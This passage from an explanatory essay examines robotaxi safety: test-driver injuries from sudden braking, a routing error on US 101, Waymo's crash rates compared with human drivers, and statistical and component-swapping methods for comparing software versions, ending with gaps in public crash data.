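Caution can also cause injuries. In *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, Richman (2026) describes workplace-safety data showing at least 24 injuries to test drivers in 2024 and 2025 after robotaxis from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, braked or swerved suddenly. Most were sprains, whiplash and similar injuries. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* adds that Waymo's contractor Transdev reported 11 of the injuries in 2025, and that one driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days.

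These injuries have different causes. One Waymo car braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver missed 175 days of work. If the children were in real danger, braking hard was the right choice even though it injured the driver. Zoox drivers described hard braking for objects that weren't there, which injures people without protecting anyone. Raising the weight on safety would make both kinds of braking more common, while better perception would reduce only the false alarms. The data don't include the distance driven, so they can't show whether test drivers are injured at a higher rate than other professional drivers.

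Stopping in the wrong place can also be dangerous. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes how a routing error sent a car not approved for freeways onto US 101 in the rain. The car stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got round it during the next two minutes, but a crash followed when a fifth tried to. The planner had followed its restriction, but a map or routing fault had made doing so hazardous.

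### Crash rates across software versions

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* found that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were involved in crashes serious enough to report to police at a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo because only Waymo's mileage was available.

That figure combines data from many software versions. By the end of December 2025, Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver, more than three times the distance in the study. The study probably covers the earlier miles, so it can't show whether the more assertive driving style of 2025 changed the crash rate. A software release can also make a fleet worse at a specific task, as with the school buses, while the fleet remains much safer than human drivers overall.

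Crashes are too rare to use them to check whether each new software release is as safe as the last. IIHS counted 64 police-reportable crashes in Waymo's driverless operation, or about 1.3 per million miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise in the crash rate, at the usual 95% confidence level, Waymo would need to drive nearly 340 million miles with the old version and as many with the new one. Detecting a doubling of the rate would take about 18 million miles with each.

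### Comparing one version with the next

Counting more frequent events gives a faster answer. If the old version wrongly passed one stopped school bus in 1,000 and the new one passed one in 100, then over 1,000 encounters each, the old version would commit about one violation and the new one about ten. Waymo found its fault by watching a rate of this kind. But somebody has to choose the event in advance, and an engineer who had never thought of the conflict between waiting for a bus and getting out of its way might not have counted wrongful passes.

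A company can look for such conflicts by testing each pair of rules in scenes where the car can't satisfy both. The roughly 15 rules in nuTonomy's early software make about 105 pairs. With 200 rules there are 19,900 pairs, too many to write scenes for by hand, though many of them will never conflict.

Running both versions through the same scenes removes much of the chance variation. Wei and colleagues sorted 8,000 test runs by whether the original policy had completed them. CounterPlay completed about 1,100 that the original had failed, but it failed about 270 that the original had completed. The net gain of over 800 doesn't show these new failures. A reviewer would want to know how many of them were crashes rather than timeouts, and whether they had anything in common, such as a pedestrian.

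To find out which component caused a change, engineers can swap parts between versions. Waymo's account of the school-bus fault implies these results:

| Prediction software | Ranking | At a stopped school bus |
|---|---|---|
| before August | original | car waits |
| August release | original | car may drive on |
| before August | corrected | car waits |
| August release | corrected | car waits |

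The second row shows that the new predictions triggered the fault, and the fourth row shows that correcting the ranking fixes it. The same approach could resolve the "and/or" in the construction recall. If a car that receives the exact position of every cone still drives between them, the planner is at fault. An end-to-end network has no separate parts to swap, so a tester has to edit the scene, for example by making the cones larger and brighter, and check whether the car's path changes.

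None of this measures how a planner trades time against risk. To measure that, a tester can vary the danger in one scene and record the level at which the car starts to slow down. In the earlier example of a row of parked cars, a planner that treats a serious injury as equal to 100 million seconds of travel time slows from 50 to 30 km/h when the chance of someone stepping out exceeds about 1 in 8 million per pass. If an update raised that threshold to 1 in 2 million, the planner would be treating the same injury as equal to 24 million seconds, or about nine months instead of just over three years. The tester would see this change in simulation before anyone was hurt, and could repeat the test for every style setting.

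Each version needs to be compared with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor. A 2% increase in risk is too small to notice in one release, but over 20 releases in a row such increases compound to a 49% increase.

People outside the companies can currently do little of this. No national US rule requires companies to report how far their automated cars drive, let alone how far on each software version or in each driving style. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, point out that redactions in the federal crash records limit what the public can learn from them. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) complained to NHTSA about gaps in its data collection and about weak statistics behind Tesla's safety claims. If each crash report included the software version, the setting and the distance driven, researchers could at least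 check whether a faster profile or a new release had a higher crash rate. To find out why, they would still need the car's log of what it had detected and which options it had rejected.
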